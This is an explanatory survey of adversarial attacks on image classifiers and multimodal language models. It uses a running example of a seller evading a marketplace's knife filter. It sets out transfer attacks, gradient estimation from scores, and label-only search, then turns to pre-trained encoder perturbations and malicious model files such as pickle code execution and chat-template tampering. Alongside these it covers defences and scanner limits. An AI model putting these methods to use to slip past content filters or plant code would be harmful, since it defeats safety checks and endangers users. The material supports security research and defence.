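Some of the other examples resemble the marketplace's business. Shown a $50 watch and a $440 watch, all the models recommended the expensive one. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheap watch to match a Rolex, all the models recommended the cheap one. The study also found that altered images often got past content filters that had rejected the originals.

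Pictures containing a lot of text were harder to attack. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could still read the article. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not if the question directed the model to the text. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual, and even then the models often mentioned the printed words. A seller whose photograph shows "chef's knife" on the packaging would face the same problem.

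The researchers also chose their source and target pictures by hand, so the success rates don't measure how often an arbitrary pair would work. This is less of a problem for the identity test, which used every pairing of the ten people. In that test, similar people were easier to swap, and attacks between people of the same gender succeeded more often than attacks across genders. With a budget of 4/255, targeted success in the identity test was close to zero for every model, and at 16/255 it was substantially higher than at 8/255.

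Zhang and colleagues argue that their success rates are lower bounds because a real attacker can test several versions in private and publish the one that works. If each version had an independent 22% chance of success, five versions would give a 71% chance that at least one worked. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a pair that fails once is probably difficult.

### Tests on later models

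Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested newer commercial models in August 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures, with targets drawn at random from a public collection, so they did not choose the pairs by hand. Their attack compares the altered picture with the target patch by patch as well as overall, and varies brightness and colour balance during the computation. They ran it alongside two earlier methods:

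| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture to be similar enough. This is an easier goal than making a model name a particular person, and the budget of 16/255 was twice the ETH Zurich study's usual one. The table therefore can't show whether models have become easier or harder to fool since May, but it does show that newer models still have the weakness.

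*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% on ten frontier models with only three CLIP encoders as surrogates. An older method averaged 36.2% with the same surrogates. Earlier attacks match the embeddings from an encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues also use several layers before it, because they found that a surrogate can resemble a hidden model's encoder more closely there. They also found that asking a model to reason for longer was not a reliable defence and could make the attack's effects worse.

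Both papers promote their authors' own attacks, so independent replication would make the exact figures more convincing. But success rates vary so much between methods that a low rate for one method is weak evidence that a model is robust. In an earlier round of tests on six commercial models, Jia and colleagues ran AnyAttack with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps as their own method. AnyAttack succeeded 0.6% of the time, while their method succeeded 75.0% of the time.

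Simple processing of incoming pictures gives some protection. On a smaller set of pairs, the new attack's average success rate was 85.5% without a defence and 80.3% after JPEG compression. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood cut the rate to 60.5%, and a network trained to remove perturbations cut it to 58.7%. Attackers could probably regain some of this lost success by adding the same processing to the random variations in their computation.

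### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the marketplace returns its classifier's scores, the seller can do without a surrogate. He raises one number in his photograph by a small amount h and notes the score for "knife", then lowers it by h and notes the score again. The difference gives the slope for that number:

slope for xᵢ ≈ ( p(x + h·eᵢ) − p(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ means "change only number i". In the two-pixel example, the photograph was (0.6, 0.2). With h = 0.01, changing the first pixel gives scores of 0.7350 and 0.7271, so its slope is about 0.39. The same test on the second pixel gives −0.20. The seller should therefore darken the first pixel and brighten the second, which is what the true gradient says, and he needed only four queries to find out.

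The marketplace's photograph has 150,528 numbers, so the same method takes 301,056 queries per gradient. At ten queries a second, one gradient takes more than eight hours. Twenty-step PGD would need over six million queries and take about a week. An attacker with the weights gets all 150,528 slopes from a single gradient computation.

Later methods need fewer queries because they use a rougher estimate. Nie and colleagues list several that rely on the model's output scores, including NES, AutoZOOM, SimBA and Square Attack.

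NES changes all the numbers at once in a random direction, measures how the score changes, and averages the results over many directions. With 50 directions, it needs 100 queries. For a photograph of this size, the estimate has a cosine of about √(50/150,528), or 0.018, with the true gradient. By the formula for transfer, each step gains about 2% of what the true gradient would give, but needs about 3,000 times fewer queries than changing the numbers one at a time.

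AutoZOOM searches in a smaller space. Suppose the seller divides his photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and changes each colour by its own fixed amount within each block. He then has 588 numbers to test instead of 150,528, and estimating one gradient takes 1,176 queries. He can no longer find patterns finer than a block, but many attacks work without them.

SimBA and Square Attack try a change to the input, keep it if the score for the correct label falls, and discard it otherwise, so they don't need to estimate a gradient.

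The seller can also combine transfer with queries by starting from a picture computed on a surrogate. That picture may already be close to the hidden model's decision boundary, so he may need fewer queries to push it across.

### Searching from labels alone

A marketplace that returns only "approved" or "blocked" gives the seller much less information. Almost all small changes to the picture leave the answer the same, so he can't measure a slope. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, two of the label-only methods that Nie and colleagues name, start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and work back toward the original.

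The seller could start with a photograph of a wooden spoon, which the classifier approves, and blend it with his photograph of the knife. If an even blend passes, he tries one with more knife in it, and if that fails, he goes halfway back. With ten queries, he can locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The picture is still a visible mixture of both objects, so he makes small changes that bring it closer to the knife photograph while keeping the approval, until buyers would no longer notice the spoon. Boundary Attack tries such changes at random, while HopSkipJumpAttack tests the labels of random points near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces.

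### Limiting and detecting queries

Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that an attacker who sends many queries is easy to detect and may exceed a service's quota. Their method doubled the set of pictures every round, so they changed it to add a fixed number of randomly chosen pictures per round after the first few rounds. An attacker who starts with 100 pictures, doubles them for three rounds and then adds 400 in each of the next three ends with 2,000, instead of the 6,400 that six rounds of doubling would produce.

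A provider can also return less information. If the two-pixel classifier rounded its scores to two decimals, both scores for the first pixel would be 0.73, and the measured slope would be zero. The seller could use a larger h to avoid this, but the slope would be less accurate. If the provider returns only a label, the seller has to use the slower search that relies on labels alone.

Query attacks can also be recognised because the attacker sends long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. A provider can store a compact fingerprint of each picture, compare new pictures with recent ones, and suspend accounts that send too many near-copies. It also has to compare pictures across accounts, since an attacker may use several. The marketplace could also count every blocked listing against the seller, which would discourage a search that takes a thousand attempts.

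These measures do little against transfer, because the attacker does the computation on his own machine. The marketplace may see only the finished picture.

### Whether secrecy protects a model

Some people conclude from these attacks that hiding a model's weights gives no protection. The argument has four premises:

- An attacker can download a similar model or train a substitute.
- Alterations computed on that model often fool the hidden one.
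- The attacker can check whether an alteration worked and try again.
- Where transfer fails, he can estimate the gradient from the hidden model's answers.

The claim about similar models is well supported for ordinary photographs, because the same few CLIP encoders served as surrogates for products from several companies. It is less well supported for a specialised model that doesn't resemble any public model.

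The main objection is that targeted attacks seldom transfer, as many studies have found. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) altered pictures in exercises so that AI assistants would give a chosen answer, and its best settings succeeded 8.7% of the time on average across five GPT models. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that decide where to click on a screen. Its targeted attacks transferred between two such models 3.37% of the time in one direction and 8.71% in the other. *JECA^2* (2026) attacked models that judge whether an image is fake. It reached 11.9% to 18.2% on closed general-purpose models, compared with 2.7% for random noise, and describes this transfer as limited.

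These results can be reconciled with the high rates in the ETH Zurich study and its successors. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks which make a model misrecognise a picture transfer consistently, while pictures designed to make it break its rules do not. They attribute this to models perceiving images in similar ways, even if they differ in what they do next. Whether a model clicks at particular coordinates or gives a particular exam answer depends on more than its encoder. But some of the low rates may also be due to weak attacks, as AnyAttack's 0.6% was.

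An attacker can test adversarial inputs against some products but not others. Anyone can try a picture on a public chat model before posting it, but an attacker may get only one attempt at fooling a security camera and never learn whether it worked.

In principle, an attacker can estimate the gradient of any model that responds to queries by using its answers. This is much less practical than it sounds, because it takes many queries and the attacker might be detected.

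Hiding the weights therefore gives some protection. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, targeted attacks computed on a single surrogate network worked every time on that network but at most 4% of the time on any other. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack less likely to succeed and may force the attacker to make more visible changes. It is a poor defence when the attacker can retry freely and a single success does serious harm. It also helps less when any wrong answer will do, as it will for the knife seller. The marketplace still has good reason to keep its classifier on the server rather than in the app, provided it also limits how often sellers can resubmit a blocked photograph.

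## Weaknesses inherited from a shared pretrained model

Moving the marketplace's classifier to a server hides its weights, but the seller can still download its encoder, MobileNet. Attackers can use a public pretrained model as a close surrogate for any private model built on it.

Some alterations computed on MobileNet may not fool the marketplace's classifier. A classifier trained from scratch could still have adversarial examples, but the seller would have a worse model on which to look for them.

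### Why a perturbation survives fine-tuning

Suppose the engineers froze the encoder and trained only a new last layer. That layer receives only the embedding of each photograph. If the seller alters his knife photograph until its embedding equals that of a wooden spoon photograph, the last layer must give both the same scores, whatever its weights are. He therefore doesn't need to know what labels the marketplace uses.

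In practice the two embeddings end up close rather than equal. If they are a distance η apart, the lead of one label over another can differ between the two pictures by at most

η · ‖w_a − w_b‖

where w_a and w_b are the last layer's weights for the two labels. With η = 0.1 and a weight difference of length 4, the leads differ by at most 0.4. If the real spoon leads with "kitchenware" over "knife" by 2.7, the altered knife leads by at least 2.3.

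Fine-tuning the encoder as well moves both embeddings. The new distance between them is at most η plus the distances they each moved, and it is smaller if they moved in the same direction. The attack therefore becomes less reliable the more an engineer changes the encoder.

Fine-tuning also changes some layers more than others. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong compared the weights of image encoders before and after fine-tuning and found that layers near the output changed most. The earliest layers mainly detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, so further training changes them little.

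### Pre-trained adversarial perturbations

Ban and Dong used this to design a universal perturbation that an attacker can compute before anyone has fine-tuned the encoder. Ideally, the attacker would solve

max over δ of P[ F′(x + δ) ≠ F′(x) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where F′ is the fine-tuned model and x is a picture from its task. He has neither F′ nor its pictures, so he solves a substitute problem on the public encoder:

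max over δ of E[ ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture from ImageNet, f₁ is the output of the encoder's first layer, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared values in that output. The attacker looks for a pattern δ that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible, whatever picture it is added to. Later layers then receive a distorted version of the picture. The formula contains no labels, so the same δ can be tried on any downstream model. The version of Ban and Dong's attack that is strongest on average also includes images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, which makes δ less dependent on how ImageNet pictures look.

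They tested the perturbations on models fine-tuned for ten tasks, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255. The table gives the average error rate on the altered pictures:

| Pretrained encoder | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.69% | 95.30% |

Ban and Dong call these figures attack success rates, but they include pictures that the model would have mislabelled anyway. The error rates behind the averages also varied widely. For ResNet-101, they were above 90% on five tasks and below 15% on two. Ban and Dong evaluated each perturbation at four stages of its computation and reported the best result, but an attacker who can't test the perturbation would have to guess when to stop.

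A further experiment supports their explanation. The attack worked best on ImageNet itself when it targeted the encoder's middle layers, but it worked best on the fine-tuned models when it targeted the lowest layers, which fine-tuning had changed least.

### Choosing the answer through a public encoder

Ban and Dong's attack causes any wrong answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose the answer in advance with the method of the spoon example. The attacker picks a target picture xₜ and looks for a change that satisfies

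‖E(xₜ) − E(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ η, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where E is the public encoder. They train a generator to produce a separate δ for each picture. Its loss is twice the distance between the embeddings plus the size of the change.

The main tests used ten encoders, all small networks pretrained on CIFAR-10. With the encoder frozen, the average share of altered pictures that received the target's label ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on the attacker's training pictures and the downstream task. On a version of CLIP, the averages for the three tasks ranged from 89.08% to 99.73%. A single shared δ did much worse on the small encoders, averaging 9.13% on one task where the generator reached 99.97%.

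Lei and colleagues then let the downstream training adjust six of the encoders too, and average targeted success still ranged from 84.26% to 100%. These rates probably overstate how well the attack survives fine-tuning. The downstream task was STL10, an image dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the encoders needed little change. The six also exclude the two encoders that were hardest to attack on STL10 when frozen. Average success against one of the six, ReSSL, fell from 99.64% when it was frozen to 84.26% after fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues also don't give a value for ε, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of other attacks.

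Public encoders exist for data other than images. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked models that recognise imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures from EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The attacker had the public encoder and twenty labelled recordings per class, but couldn't query the finished model.

The knife seller could copy this method with twenty photographs each of knives, kitchenware and other goods. He would run them through MobileNet and average the embeddings in each group, to get one typical embedding p_c per class. The similarity between a new photograph's embedding and each p_c then serves as a rough score for that class:

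s_c(x) = cos( E(x), p_c )

From these scores, the attacker can compute a loss and its gradient, then take one FGSM step. Cong and colleagues first rescale the embeddings to give less weight to directions that vary a lot within a class.

The new attack lowered balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. Across three general-purpose encoders, the average drop was 31.78 percentage points when the downstream model had a frozen encoder and 14.02 points when its developers had fine-tuned every layer. An earlier attack that displaced the embeddings without using any labels lowered balanced accuracy by 5.93 points across both kinds of model. The new attack also worked with labelled recordings from another laboratory's dataset, lowering accuracy on the movement task by an average of 16.70 points, although the attacker had 74 recordings per class in that test.

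Some of these models were fragile even to random noise. Noise of the same maximum size as the attack lowered one emotion model's score from 78.25% to 60.96%, and the attack lowered it to 29.47%. But noise barely affected most of the others, so for them the direction of the change mattered. An attacker would also have to alter the digital recording before the model processes it, which is harder than uploading a photograph to a marketplace.

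### Sixty deepfake detectors

These attacks show that a public encoder is useful to an attacker. Measuring how much it helps requires models that differ in one respect at a time. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, built sixty such models, all of them classifiers that label pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. They trained one detector for every combination of

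- six architectures, of which three were convolutional networks and three were transformers
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on a face-recognition dataset
- five training sets, one for each of four kinds of manipulation and one containing all four

Each attack altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, using each of 60 detectors in turn as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The altered pictures were then tested on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the original picture as fake accepted the altered one as authentic.

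One attack was AutoAttack, without the component that needs at least three labels. The other, called CW–EOT, combined a Carlini-Wagner loss with expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise.

Simple averages could mislead here, because two detectors with the same pretraining may also share an architecture or training data. The researchers therefore compared matched pairs. To isolate pretraining, they fixed the architecture and training data of both surrogate and target, then compared success when the two had the same kind of pretraining with success when they didn't. They did the same for the other characteristics:

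| What surrogate and target share | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

All eight gains were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For pretraining, the 95% confidence intervals were 7.58 to 11.20 points and 16.42 to 26.09 points.

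But two models can have the same kind of pretraining without starting from the same downloaded file. The pretraining figures average 870 comparisons, and in 750 of them the surrogate and target have different architectures, so they can't have started from the same weights. They share only the pretraining images and task. The gain therefore mostly reflects what different networks learn from the same data, which fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that such networks pick up the same faint patterns. A seller who has the marketplace's actual encoder should do better. The headline comparisons don't isolate that case, but Mamede and colleagues have released the results for every pair, so someone could calculate the effect of sharing an encoder.

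Most individual attempts failed, with AutoAttack succeeding 7.21% of the time and CW–EOT 19.52%, averaged over all surrogates. The attacks were sound, since both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were computed on.

The paper's 64.48% figure comes from a different calculation. Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as a success if any altered version from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. They excluded surrogates with the target's architecture and those trained on all of the target's manipulated pictures. For a detector trained on one kind of manipulation, this leaves thirty surrogates, each used with two attacks, so every picture has sixty altered versions.

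Counting a picture as a success if any surrogate's version fools the target raises the success rate. Suppose an attacker has ten pictures and three surrogates, and each surrogate's alterations fool the target on two pictures, with no overlap. The average success rate is 20%, but at least one version works for six of the ten pictures, or 60%. If the attacker gets only one attempt per picture, he can't count on reaching 60%, because he doesn't know which surrogate to use.

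For the same reason, 64.48% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these altered pictures. He could reach it only by trying the versions on the target until one worked, which a marketplace would allow if it let sellers resubmit blocked photographs without limit. A better attack might exceed this figure. It is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do without a model with similar pretraining, because half of the thirty surrogates share the target's kind of pretraining. With all 59 other detectors in the pool, the figure rises to 96.37%.

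The researchers trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs. Some of the detectors were also weak. On a test set with all four kinds of manipulation, they ranked a random fake above a random authentic picture 75.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, ran a smaller study on networks closer to the marketplace's. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 and two larger ImageNet networks on four datasets, then attacked them using their weights. PGD reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.20% to between 14.35% and 41.65%, depending on ε. These results confirm that fine-tuned networks have adversarial examples, but they are weak evidence that the networks inherit them, because the researchers didn't compute any attack on the original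 pretrained networks or compare the fine-tuned networks with ones trained from scratch.

The test may also have been faulty. Random noise reduced DenseNet121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.37% to between 17.24% and 50.76%, almost the same range as PGD. The smallest ε was 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, and noise that faint should hardly affect accuracy.

### What a developer can do about it

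The simplest response is to change more of the encoder. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning every layer more than halved the average drop in accuracy, from 31.78 points to 14.02. It didn't help with MIRepNet, an encoder pretrained specifically for imagined movements. The attack lowered MIRepNet's accuracy by 44.06 and 47.52 points when the encoder was frozen, and by 48.61 and 59.92 points after full fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that an encoder already suited to its task changes little in further training. If so, fine-tuning would give the least protection to the developers who benefit most from a specialised encoder.

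The marketplace could go further and retrain the early layers from random weights, which should weaken attacks such as Ban and Dong's. But it had too few photographs to train a good network, which is why it downloaded MobileNet. It could instead choose an unusual architecture and keep the choice secret. Attacks in the detector study worked better when the models shared an architecture, which suggests that this would help, at least until the seller tries several popular encoders and finds one similar enough.

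In robust pretraining, the publisher would train the encoder on adversarial examples before releasing it, so that every downstream model started with fewer weaknesses. Mamede and colleagues recommend testing whether this reduces transfer, but all sixty of their detectors had ordinary pretraining. The publisher would also have to persuade companies to use the robust encoder, since robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered pictures and every company's model would lose some accuracy as a result.

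Developers can also apply adversarial training during fine-tuning. Gen-AF, a 2024 method, does this for pretrained encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in one setting Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%.

Their own defence, ZePAD, tries to avoid this loss by using three encoders. Two are public encoders that the developer trains further on adversarial examples. The developer trains the third on unaltered pictures from the task itself. Each encoder has its own last layer, and ZePAD gives more weight to the more confident answers. If m is an encoder's highest score for any label, its weight is proportional to

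m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

An encoder with a top score of 0.9 therefore counts about six times as much as one with a top score of 0.5. The third encoder is expected to be most confident on ordinary pictures, and the other two on altered ones.

In the best case, which used photographs of house numbers, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 13.11% to 86.97% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 66.41% to 94.59%. Much of the second gain probably comes from adding an encoder trained on house numbers to one pretrained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10, where the original encoder already suited the task, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose only from 93.34% to 93.57%, but accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27%.

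In these tests, the attacker computed his perturbation on one public encoder, although the defended model contained three. In an experiment with a single victim encoder, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence, 59.40% after the two other encoders were added without adversarial training, and 74.71% with the complete defence. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker had not used in his computation. An attacker who guessed the second public encoder could also use it as a surrogate, and would then lack only the third.

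Lei and colleagues designed ZePAD against untargeted attacks, so its results don't show that it would stop the targeted attack from the same research group. ZePAD also runs three encoders for each picture, which matters little on a server but could be a serious burden on a phone.

### Models inside phones

If a classifier runs inside a phone app, the seller can extract the finished model, including the last layer and every change from fine-tuning, which is more useful to him than a surrogate. In the recent detector study, attacks computed on a detector's own weights almost always succeeded, while most of those computed on other detectors failed.

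Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that most model files in Android apps were unprotected. Encryption makes extraction harder, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker can look for them in memory.

Apple faced this problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs people upload to iCloud. Its NeuralHash system uses an encoder to turn a photograph into 128 numbers, then reduces these to 96 bits, called a hash. Similar pictures should get the same hash, so a phone could compare a photograph's hash with those of known abuse images. An early version of the encoder was already in Apple's operating systems. Within about two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted it and published a way to run it on an ordinary computer, and other people soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash.

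With access to the encoder, someone could alter an illegal picture until its hash no longer matched, or alter an innocent picture until its hash matched one in the database. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. It had also planned to require about thirty matches before taking any action, to check matching pictures with a second hash on its servers, and to have people review them. These measures would have reduced the harm from false matches, but they would not have caught an illegal picture that failed to match on the phone. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after wide criticism, mostly about privacy and surveillance.

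NeuralHash was Apple's own encoder, so this case involved extraction, not a weakness inherited from a public model. The case also shows why the marketplace would gain little by running its encoder on the phone and keeping only the last layer on the server. The seller could still alter his picture of a knife so that its embedding matched a spoon's, and the hidden last layer would give the two pictures nearly the same scores.

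## Model files that run code when they are loaded

A downloaded model can harm the marketplace before it classifies any photographs. When the engineers load their encoder file, their computer may run code that the publisher put in it. That code has the same access to files, passwords and the network as any program the engineers start themselves.

A model file can run code when it is loaded because a computer needs code to do the model's arithmetic, as well as the weights and the architecture. The file can be a plain list of numbers if the engineers' own software already contains that code, but a file that has to contain instructions for rebuilding the model is partly a program.

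### Pickle

Most machine learning developers work in the programming language Python, which has a built-in module called pickle for saving things to a file and restoring them later. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. For a small encoder, the instructions might be:

1. Make an empty table.
2. Import the function that builds a block of weights. (A function is a named piece of code that other code can run.)
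3. Call that function, giving it the shape of the first layer and the place where its numbers are stored.
4. Put the result in the table under the name "layer 1".
5. Do the same for the other layers, then hand over the table.

The danger is in steps 2 and 3. A pickle file can name almost any function on the computer, and Python imports and calls that function while still reading the file. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands instead of one that builds a layer. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a good encoder, so the engineers may notice nothing wrong.

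*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third risky operation, altering, to importing and calling. A pickle file can change objects that already exist in the running program, outside the model being loaded.

Pickle files can call functions when they are loaded, which has a legitimate use. Developers of a machine learning library (a collection of ready-made code) can specify which function should restore each kind of object, so even complicated models survive being saved and reopened. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have publicised the dangers of untrusted pickle files since 2011, and that researchers have since found files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider control of the computer.

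### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A Safetensors file contains the weights and a block of text, called metadata, that includes the name and shape of each layer's weights. The loader reads the metadata and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support the format's reputation for security. Many leading language models now use it by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

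GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, followed in August 2023. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a GGUF file as having a header, metadata and the weights. The metadata includes a chat template, the text that determines how software lays out a conversation for the model. An attacker can also tamper with this template.

With these formats, the user's software must already include the code for the model's layers. Several other formats are meant to describe the whole model without containing a program. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, saves a model's structure in JSON, a text format for structured data. So does Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library. ONNX describes a model as a chain of operations from a fixed list. Digregorio and colleagues explain that this makes harmful code unlikely,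 but ONNX can't represent every model and is much less suitable for further training.

A JSON file can't run code by itself, but if it contains the name of a function and the loader calls that function, the result is much the same as with pickle. The security of such a format depends on which names the loader accepts.

### Custom code beside the weights

A new kind of model may use layers that no library contains yet. Its publisher then puts Python files in the same repository as the weights, and the user's software has to run those files to build the model. The download therefore contains a program even if the weights are in Safetensors.

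Hugging Face's transformers library runs Python files from a model's repository only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The files then run with that user's full permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Its repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration, and the usual way of loading the model includes turning on trust_remote_code.

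Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Four other platforms bring the total to about 46,000, but some of these are probably copies because one platform mirrors repositories from elsewhere.

The researchers also ran several analysis tools on the code that would execute during loading. One tool found at least one problem in 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings concerned a minor coding habit. A tool that searches for known malware patterns found matches in 6.98% of the repositories, mostly because it wrongly detected a file format for 3D drawings. These results are decent evidence that some of the code was written carelessly, but very weak evidence of malice.

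More worryingly, users have little protection from this code. Hugging Face's scanners mainly examine model files rather than the Python files beside them, and none of the five platforms confines custom code to an isolated environment. Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions among developers, many of whom wrongly believed that the option only allowed the library to load metadata.

### How common pickle still is

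Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found that 929 of the repositories (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The most popular of these files was in an OpenAI repository with 7.2 million monthly downloads, and Nvidia and IBM had also published pickle-based files.

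Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 44.9% of popular repositories, for March 2025. The two studies sampled different repositories, so the gap does not show that pickle use fell by four fifths in a year. The earlier sample included popular repositories of any age, many of which may predate Safetensors, whereas the later one covered only new repositories. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file extension alone, but that probably explains little of the gap, because Qin and colleagues started from extensions too and had to discard only 580 of 10,125 suspected files.

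The older repositories still matter because people download them. In March 2025, repositories that offered a model only as pickle had over 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and Safetensors versions had 1.7 billion, but nobody knows how many of those downloads fetched the pickle version.

Pickle files can also appear in derivatives of models that were released without them. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in Safetensors. A company that downloads a derivative may therefore take on a risk that was absent from the original.

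### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader reads pickle files but only lets them use functions from an approved list. The best known is PyTorch's weights-only loader, the library's default since version 2.6. Its list covers little beyond what PyTorch needs to rebuild weights.

Many legitimate models use functions that aren't on this loader's list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would refuse. Users and library authors often respond by switching the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does so automatically because its models use unlisted functions. One flair model with over a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was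 harmless, which few users would do.

The PickleBall system makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to work out which functions a model of the expected type could need, and blocks all others. If a file refers to an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and stops the program only if something tries to use the dummy. This lets a model load when the blocked function is needed only for data that won't be used, such as old training records.

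They tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. ModelScan and ModelTracer are scanners, which report suspicious files but don't control what a file may do:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
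| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every attack but also rejected many harmless models, mostly from a few libraries. PyTorch's loader accepted every harmless model from twelve of the sixteen libraries tested and none from the other four. Of the 51 models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors. These failed mainly because their files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. PickleBall might cause few problems for a company that doesn't use YOLO or a few other libraries, but a company that relies on YOLO would probably turn it off.

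Stopping all 84 attacks is also not conclusive evidence that PickleBall is secure. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless and, more importantly, the attackers who made the others weren't trying to defeat PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might build an attack entirely out of approved functions, though they know of no case. Restricted loaders can also have ordinary bugs. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports one that bypasses PyTorch's weights-only setting.

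### Scanners and false alarms

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it, so it doesn't break models that need unusual functions. The user then decides what to do about a warning.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless files on which Qin and colleagues tried it, or 25.1%. Applied to all 9,544 pickle-based files in their survey, that rate would produce

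0.251 × 9,544 ≈ 2,400 false alarms

Checking them at ten minutes per alarm would take 400 hours. This is only an illustration, because the sample wasn't random. It consisted of 685 files with no Hugging Face scan result and 21 that the site had already labelled "unsafe". Without those 21, the rate is 22.8% and the estimate falls to about 2,200 alarms. Hugging Face's actual labels suggest that the problem is at least this large. Of the 8,859 files in the survey with a scan result, the site labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

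So many false alarms make a true one hard to recognise. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious and the scanner always catches it. In a thousand files, the scanner raises one true alarm and about 250 false ones, so a flagged file has a 0.4% chance of being malicious. An engineer who has dismissed a dozen such warnings will probably dismiss the next one.

Most scanners classify a file by the functions it names. Many YOLO models use a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use the same function as a step towards something harmful, so these scanners flag it wherever it appears, even in harmless models.

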